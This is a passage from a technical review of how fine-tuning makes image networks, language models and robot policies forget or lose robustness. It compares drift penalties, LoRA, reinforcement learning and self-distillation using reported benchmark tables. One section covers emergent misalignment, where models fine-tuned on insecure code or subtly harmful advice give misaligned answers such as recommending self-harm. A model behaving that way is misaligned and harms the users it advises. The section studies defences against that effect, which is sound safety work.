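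The same reasoning suggests that a penalty on several layers should also protect the features of images it never uses. Mukhoti and colleagues applied the penalty only to satellite images and found that the features of ordinary photographs and traffic signs also stayed closer to the original ones than under any other method. This is encouraging evidence, though not a guarantee, that a penalty on a narrow set of images does not leave the features of all other images free to drift.

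### The output anchor in sequential training

Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45. The first three columns of numbers below show the final probe accuracy minus the best probe accuracy at any earlier stage. "Last-layer features" is the method of Jung and colleagues.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Six other datasets | Final accuracy on RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
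| FT | −7.1 | −2.3 | −5.1 | 95.3 |
| LP-FT | −6.5 | −1.6 | −4.2 | 94.3 |
| Output LwF | −3.8 | −2.9 | −4.2 | 94.2 |
| Last-layer features | −3.2 | −2.3 | −3.8 | 93.9 |
| L2-SP | −4.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
| LDIFS | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 95.0 |
| Joint training on all data so far | 0.0 | −0.1 | −4.7 | 95.2 |

Output LwF roughly halved the forgetting of house numbers but was no better than LP-FT on the six datasets outside the sequence. Results were much the same for two other sequences, where scores on the outside datasets fell by 4.1 points with output LwF and changed by −0.2 and +0.2 points with LDIFS. The weight penalty also protected the outside datasets far better than output LwF did, which agrees with EWC's large lead over output LwF on ImageNet-RIB.

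Joint training kept performance on both earlier tasks almost unchanged but lost nearly as much as FT on the outside datasets, because it had no images from them. For a network like CLIP, joint training therefore gives an upper bound only for the tasks whose data it includes. Most of CLIP's abilities come from pretraining data that nobody outside OpenAI can add to the training set.

### Accuracy under distribution shift

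Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared several anchors for fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Results in the table are averages over three runs, and the distribution shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. "Fixed reference" is a penalty for departing from the original network's responses.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 |
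| FT | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Fixed reference | 82.1 | 59.6 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 59.4 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 60.6 |
| Model Stock | 84.1 | 62.4 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 |

L2-SP made almost no difference here, but its penalty may have been too weak. Its ImageNet accuracy was no lower than FT's, whereas in Mukhoti and colleagues' ImageNet experiment L2-SP lowered accuracy by about a point. Penalising departures from the original responses raised accuracy under shift by 2.5 points and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.8. Model Stock, which averages weights, gained more under shift and had the highest ImageNet accuracy.

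CaRot and TRACER both use a reference network that changes during training. A fixed reference holds the network back from the new task's best solution for as long as training continues. A common alternative is a reference that follows the network:

reference ← m · reference + (1 − m) · current network

This is an exponential moving average, so the pretrained weights' share of the reference shrinks over time. With m = 0.999 and an update at every step, they make up 37% of the reference after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then, the penalty is comparing the network with something very close to itself.

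TRACER instead uses a reference that averages the network's weights over the whole of training, counting the beginning and end more heavily. At the final step, the first tenth of training accounts for about a fifth of this average. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that the difference between the network's predictions and the reference's shrank steadily with an exponential average but stayed larger and more stable with TRACER's, so the penalty continued to have an effect throughout training.

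In the linear model, TRACER's moving reference provably lets the network reach the new task's solution while keeping the pretrained weights in directions outside the span of the training data. But plain fine-tuning ends at the same point there, so the theorem can't explain why TRACER is more robust. The benefit must come from what happens before training converges, or from the nonlinearity of real networks.

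The 5.9-point lead over the fixed reference probably overstates the value of the new average, because TRACER also trains with CLIP's original image–text objective, as FLYP does, and compares the network with its reference in four ways. CaRot is a closer comparison because it combines the same objective with an exponential average. TRACER leads it by 1.4 points. With a ResNet-50, the two methods were level under shift. With a larger transformer, TRACER led by 1.2 points under shift but trailed by 0.7 on ImageNet.

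Even those differences need some caution, because the paper's two main tables give different results for LP-FT with the same network, 59.4% and 61.3% across the same four shifts. However, TRACER trains faster than CaRot. A pass through ImageNet takes about 22 minutes with TRACER, 29 with CaRot and 16 with plain FT.

### Choosing which features may change

A distance penalty restricts how far the features move but not in which direction. SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to restrict which recognisable concepts can change. For a ViT-B/16, the autoencoder describes each image by 16 active concepts out of 2,048. The loss is

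task loss + λ₁‖Δr − DΔs‖² + (λ₂/2048) Σ |sₖ|

Δr is the change in the image's features, Δs is the change in its concept activations, and D is the dictionary that turns concepts back into features. The middle term penalises any change that the dictionary can't express. The last sum covers only concepts that were inactive in the original network's description of that image, so the network can freely strengthen or weaken the ones already present.

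For example, zero-shot CLIP classified an image of a pirate ship as a schooner, and the schooner concept was the most active. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship concept was stronger, and the schooner concept was weaker but still active.

The table gives results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, including the average over the same four shifts. Morelli and colleagues ran the last three methods themselves and took the FT and WiSE-FT figures from earlier papers.

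| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Restriction to 16 fixed directions (PCA) | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| Squared penalty on last-layer features | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts add almost nothing to the accuracy of a plain feature penalty. They argue for SAE-FT mainly because it lets people inspect what changed. It may also help when the original network is weak on the new task. On iWildCam, it scored 38.1 under shift, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, although SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 between runs. On satellite images, both methods scored 42.8%.

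SAE-FT is also sensitive to the design of the autoencoder. With 32 active concepts instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5% to 72.0%. The researchers did not retune the penalties for this test, so better settings might recover some of the lost accuracy.

A last-layer penalty worked well here but not in Mukhoti and colleagues' EuroSAT experiment, perhaps because the training images here were more varied. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, so holding the final features of its images in place constrains much of the network's behaviour. EuroSAT has only ten classes of landscape seen from above, so the earlier layers can change far more without altering the final features of its images. The two experiments also measured different things, so this explanation is a guess.

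SAE-FT's 64.6% and TRACER's 65.5% don't show which method is better, because the baselines in the two papers differ by 2 points, about twice the gap between the methods. Plain fine-tuning of a CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 59.1% in the SAE-FT comparison and 57.1% in the TRACER comparison.

Morelli and colleagues also tested SigLIP2, a more recent image–text network. Its zero-shot accuracy under shift averaged 71.8%, and plain FT lowered this to 60.5%. WiSE-FT, a simple average of weights from 2021, reached 72.8%, nearly as high as the 73.0% of SAE-FT, which was designed five years later. Their ImageNet accuracies were also close, at 84.8% for WiSE-FT and 85.3% for SAE-FT.

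### Weights, flatness and features together

Chopra and colleagues argue that a robust network needs weights close to the pretrained ones, a flat loss (one that small changes to the weights barely raise) and stable features. Their theorem bounds the worst error across ordinary, shifted and attacked images by the training error plus a term for each of these properties and some terms that training can't control.

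Their method, GRACE, has a part for each property. Its low-rank corrections keep the weights close to the original ones. For flatness, it trains the network to withstand small weight changes that raise the loss, with a more flexible search for such changes in layers where the loss curves more sharply. For feature stability, it takes an image's features under three conditions (clean, attacked, and with altered weights) and penalises the volume that the three vectors span:

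volume = √|det G|

where G is the 3 × 3 table of their dot products. The volume is near zero when the three vectors agree, but it is also zero whenever they lie in one plane. If the clean and weight-altered features coincide, the attacked features can point anywhere without any penalty. The formula is therefore a weaker constraint than a direct penalty on the distances between them.

The combination greatly improves adversarial robustness but not accuracy under natural shifts. These results are for a CLIP ViT-B/32, which has less capacity than the ViT-B/16 above because it divides images into larger patches.

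| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.4 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| FT | 74.9 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 25.4 |

The 57.0% OOD accuracy in GRACE's abstract is the mean of the 54.4% in the table and a zero-shot accuracy of 59.6% on eight unrelated datasets, so it mixes robustness on the task with retention of other abilities. On ImageNet-A and a related set of difficult photographs, GRACE averaged 22.7%, compared with 25.8% for FT and 36.2% for WiSE-FT, so its resistance to computed attacks evidently did not carry over to naturally difficult images.

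### Holding attention in place

In vision transformers, the attention maps could also be held in place. These maps record how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch, and people often take them to show which parts of the image the network uses. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, from August 2026, tests whether copying these maps also transfers robustness.

The study used a small vision transformer and 100 ImageNet classes. One set of students started from a teacher's weights and was fine-tuned as usual. A second set started from random weights and learned the task while matching the teacher's attention maps, so these students had to develop their own features. A third set trained from random weights without a teacher.

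The student copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly, with an average divergence of 0.017. After fine-tuning the divergence was 1.65, even though the fine-tuned networks had started with the teacher's attention. Yet the fine-tuned networks were more robust. Robustness here is OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, not the effective robustness defined earlier. The table shows fine-tuning's lead over attention copying on this score, in percentage points.

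| Run | Epoch at which copying stopped early | Fine-tuning's lead at that point | Fine-tuning's lead after copying ran for all 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 220 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 290 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The early stops followed a common rule that ends training when validation accuracy levels off. Robustness was still rising at that point, so the rule made attention copying look worse than it was. In the most closely examined run, attention settled by epoch 24, but robustness rose until nearly epoch 300. Matching the teacher's attention was therefore not enough to make a network robust, and most of the improvement after attention settled must have come from the features.

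The copied attention still seems to have been useful. After the full 300 epochs, these students kept about 49% of their accuracy under shift, while networks trained without a teacher kept about 42%. One explanation is that good attention helps a network learn robust features, given enough time.

The researchers also changed the copied attention directly, by adding a penalty that made different patches attend to different places. The strongest penalty changed how much attention varied between patches by half the difference between the copied and fine-tuned networks, but had no detectable effect on robustness at equal accuracy. With only three runs per setting, the test could have missed an effect of a few points.

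The result for natural shifts did not extend to artificial corruptions. Even after full training, the attention-copying students scored 71% on corrupted images, while a network trained without a teacher scored 72% and a fine-tuned one scored 75%. The 72% and 75% figures each come from a single run.

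## Do the same trade-offs appear in language models and robot policies?

Language models and robot policies also lose old abilities as they learn new ones. Penalizing changes in a language model's outputs can preserve its earlier behaviour well, but it can also stop the model from learning unfamiliar tasks. A robot policy can keep nearly all its skill at earlier tasks under the original conditions but lose most of that skill when the scene or the wording of the instructions changes.

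### Translating the penalties

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The counterpart of output LwF is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities p₀ and the current model's probabilities p:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σᵢ p₀ᵢ log(p₀ᵢ / pᵢ)

At a temperature of 1, this differs from Li and Hoiem's penalty only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. Feature LwF corresponds to a penalty on changes in the hidden states, the vectors each layer computes for each token.

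Language models differ most from image networks in how they use the head. An image network usually gets a new head for its new classes, but a language model keeps its old one because every task uses the same vocabulary. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a head that already works, which makes the main cause of distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theorems much weaker. Text classifiers built on models such as BERT are an exception because they do get a new head, and the workshop paper *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* recommends LP-FT for models of this kind.

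Fine-tuning changes a language model's features even when it starts with the pretrained head. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 15 language models without adding any randomly initialized weights. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the features changed more in the layers closer to the output. The larger updates those layers receive explain only part of this pattern. When Billa made the relative size of the updates equal in every layer, the pattern disappeared in some models and persisted in others.

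Sharing one head also creates a conflict that output LwF avoids. An image network has separate outputs for the old and new classes, so it can in principle learn the new ones without changing its old probabilities. In a language model, the task loss and the penalty pull on the same probabilities. If the model could set them freely, the best compromise would be

p = (q + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

where q is the distribution of next tokens in the training data and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the training data and the original model count equally.

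### LoRA in language models

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained the model on either programming or mathematics, using up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or about 100 million tokens of questions and answers. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

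After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the general tests. The best LoRA model solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. After training on raw mathematical text, LoRA forgot only slightly less than full fine-tuning (61.6% against 61.3% on the general tests), and it solved at most 20.3% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the maths data, which contained a lot of ordinary English, was closer to what the model had seen in pretraining.

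The rank of LoRA's weight corrections controls this trade-off by limiting how many independent directions the corrections can change. LoRA learned more and forgot more at higher ranks. When trained on programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the new task but forgot less.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new task equally well, but LoRA forgot more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes LoRA's corrections according to how much they are likely to disturb earlier abilities. This reduced forgetting by about 4 points compared with ordinary LoRA, though stronger penalties made the model learn less or learn more slowly.

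### Predicting forgetting from the outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, and on a simulated robot task with a larger model. They trained dozens of models with each method, without a KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal. On the chemistry questions, SFT had the same trade-off with models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

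They trace the difference to how far the output probabilities move. Many answers can be equally correct. RL shifts probability among answers the model already produces fairly often, while SFT pulls it towards whatever answers the training data contains.

A toy task from the paper shows how large the difference can be. A small network has to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Suppose the original network gives the even digits a total probability of 80% for some image, including 10% for the digit 0. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest makes the network always right for that image, with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 from the original. Training it to answer 0 every time makes it just as accurate, but raises the divergence to ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions,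 RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the original.

In the toy network, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for the size of the weight changes and 52% to 55% for the size of the activation changes. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, though the comparison with weights and activations covers only the toy network. In a more direct test of the explanation, SFT on the correct labels closest to the toy network's original outputs caused even less forgetting than RL did.

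This doesn't necessarily contradict the image experiments, where output LwF protected other abilities less well than penalties on the weights or on features at several depths. A good predictor of forgetting may not be a good thing to penalize. Without a penalty, a small change in the outputs may be a sign that little has changed anywhere in the network, but an output penalty can hold the outputs in place on the training inputs while the rest of the network still changes.

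### Self-distillation

RL needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses example answers, as SFT does, but puts each example in the model's prompt. The model with the example in its prompt is the teacher, and the same model without the example is the student. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

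The teacher is useful because it solves the task while staying close to the original model. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% with the relevant example in its prompt. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. A model trained on three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it began to lose each skill once the next task started.

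A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), provides the teacher with feedback on the student's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO did better than GRPO, a common RL method, at balancing performance on a new coding task against forgetting.

Training on longer sequences of tasks gave the opposite result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, SDPO scored 56.4% on mathematics after the first stage, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of training, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's 32.7%. Its final score on tool use was 9.9%, far below the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

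SDPO did even worse when the teacher was a moving average of the student, with 5% of the student's weights mixed in at each step. That model collapsed after the third stage. Wang and colleagues argue that the teacher picks up the student's errors and then trains the student on them at every token. When they trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps avoided much of the damage and raised the average over five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%.

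These results show that training on a model's own responses isn't enough to prevent forgetting. They don't refute the method that uses example answers, because Wang and colleagues tested SDPO. The theory is also incomplete. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) notes that earlier work leaves open how the extra information given to the teacher shapes what the student learns.

### Keeping safe behaviour during fine-tuning

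Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations, a problem called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm in reply to an everyday question. One partial explanation is that the model forgets its safety training, which would make drift penalties a natural defence.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples in each domain. The defences included a KL penalty on the next-token probabilities and LDIFS, which here penalized changes in hidden states at every fifth layer. With LoRA, neither needs a second copy of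 the model in memory, because switching off the corrections restores the original.

They also tried mixing in 5% of safe instruction data. They chose examples whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, and left out refusals.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight model, in percent. The first two rows are simple averages over the four harmful datasets, and the third is an average over three versions of an arithmetic task in which the operators have swapped meanings.

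| | No defence | KL penalty | LDIFS | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions | 18.8 | 1.6 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmful answers in the training domain | 35.7 | 19.2 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| Correct answers, swapped arithmetic | 34.0 | 0.3 | 34.0 | 35.7 |
| Correct answers, questions in Faroese | 41.6 | 44.6 | 39.5 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the general misalignment, but the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of, so the penalty doesn't block every unfamiliar task. Kaczér and colleagues also count harmful answers in the training domain as a sign that the model can still learn from the data. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers might well prefer a defence that blocks those answers too.

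The complete failure on swapped arithmetic is surprising because the penalty strength was only 0.1. At that strength, the formula for the best compromise gives the training data ten times as much weight as the original model. The penalty may have slowed learning too much for a single pass through the data, or its scale relative to the task loss may have differed from the scale the formula assumes.

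No setting of the KL penalty prevented general misalignment while still allowing full learning. At a strength of 0.03, the model learned the harmful domains almost fully, but 10.7% of its general answers were misaligned. A strength of 0.3 eliminated general misalignment but also prevented most of the learning. In a separate test with RL on school maths problems, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a strength of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a strength of 1.

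LDIFS appears harmless but useless in the table, and its results hardly changed between strengths of 0.01 and 1. The penalty was probably too weak throughout, because a strong enough penalty on the hidden states would have to slow learning, and none of the strengths tested did. The experiment therefore leaves open whether holding features in place can preserve safe behaviour.

Results for the larger model were similar, except that the KL penalty beat the 5% mixture of selected data, cutting general misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% rather than 4.5%. Raising the mixture to 50% cut misalignment to 0.3%. Most of these figures come from single runs, with another language model judging the answers. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that a little further training without the KL penalty brings the misalignment back.

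### Low forgetting without robustness

Robot policies now often start from a pretrained vision-language model, with added layers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several recent studies found that such policies forget almost nothing when they learn tasks one after another, as long as training replays some old demonstrations. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also holds when conditions change.

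The researchers fine-tuned a policy called Pi0 on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Within each suite, the policy learned the tasks one after another. They kept 1,000 frames from each earlier task, and these made up half of each training batch. After each task, they tested the policy on all the tasks so far, both in the original scenes and in LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, image noise, instruction wording or the robot's starting position.

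For a task i, forgetting is the average over all later tests k of

success on i just after learning it − success on i at test k

The table gives success as a proportion of attempts and averages both measures over the ten tasks.

| Suite | Original scenes: success after learning | Original scenes: forgetting | Changed scenes: success after learning | Changed scenes: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
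| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the original scenes, forgetting was close to zero, and in three suites later training slightly improved performance on the earlier tasks. In the changed scenes, the policy lost at least three quarters of its initial success on average, and success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. LIBERO-10 has the lowest forgetting under shift only because the policy's initial success there was already very low.

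Low forgetting is therefore not evidence of robustness, even on the same tasks. Replay trains the policy to keep succeeding in the replayed scenes, which all came from the original conditions. Replay had the same limit in Andreassen and colleagues' image experiment. LoRA didn't prevent the loss of robustness either, although Ruiz and colleagues used it for both the language model and the layers that produce movements.

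The damage doesn't seem specific to any one kind of change. In the Spatial and Object suites, the same tasks tended to succeed or fail at the same points in training whether the camera, the background or the wording had changed. Features from the vision encoder, which processes the camera images, drifted almost equally in original and changed scenes, with a difference of at most 0.02 in CKA. The difference was larger in the combined image and language features, and largest in the layers that produce movements.

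Ruiz and colleagues tested whether the policy had lost the information it needed by training linear probes to read the positions of the gripper and the object from the policy's features. Probes trained on the original scenes failed badly in changed ones. For the object's position, their typical error was larger than if they had always guessed the average. New probes trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the accuracy. The features still contained most of the information, but in a form that a readout trained on the original scenes couldn't use.

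This resembles an image network whose old head no longer fits its features, but it may not fully explain the collapse. The transferred probes did worst in over 90% of the combinations of task and training stage, presumably including many where the policy had just learned a task and could still do it under shift. The study also covers one policy, one replay strategy and one run, and some of the changed conditions had as few as four test scenes for a task.

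### RAFT against merging and weight penalties

Adapting a robot policy to a single task can also make it less robust. In *RAFT* (2026), Grover, Kolobov and Shah propose to teach the policy what matters in a scene before teaching it how to move. In the first stage, a vision-language model labels the demonstrations with object outlines, key points and descriptions, and the policy learns to predict these labels through LoRA corrections to its weights. The second stage freezes the corrections and trains most of the policy's other weights on the demonstrated movements.

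The experiments compared RAFT with ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that keep the policy close to the pretrained one. RETAIN averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, as WiSE-FT does. DeLock penalizes changes to the vision encoder's weights and also adjusts how the instruction guides the policy when it runs. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, over the original setup and four changes to it.

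| Task | FT | RETAIN | DeLock | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pick and place | 80 | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| Two-armed robot, opening a box and filling it | 35 | 29 | 36 | 70 |

On another physical robot, RAFT succeeded in 75% of trials under changed conditions and ordinary fine-tuning in 28%, although their success rates were within 3 percentage points in the original setup.

Neither weight averaging nor DeLock's weight penalty clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on these two tasks. The penalty may not have helped because it protects the vision encoder, which was the most stable part of the policy in Ruiz and colleagues' study. When Grover and colleagues froze the encoder during ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate in simulation stayed at 79.6%. Weight averaging may have failed because the original policy was too weak on the new task, as CLIP was on wildlife photographs.

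Freezing the corrections and the order of training both mattered. In simulated pick and place, letting the second stage change the corrections lowered average success from 83.2% to 74.0%. Training on the labels and movements together lowered it to 63.2%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. Linear probes identified the object with 51% to 53% accuracy from RAFT's later layers, compared with 45% from those of the ordinarily fine-tuned policy and 40% from those of the original policy.

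RAFT therefore adds information about the task as well as protecting what the model learned in pretraining. The other methods didn't have the extra labels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of limiting drift. RAFT's 3-point lead in simulation, over 530 trials per method, could also be chance. The gains on the physical robots are much larger, but those policies were trained on only 50 or 100 demonstrations, and the gains may not carry over to policies trained on more data.
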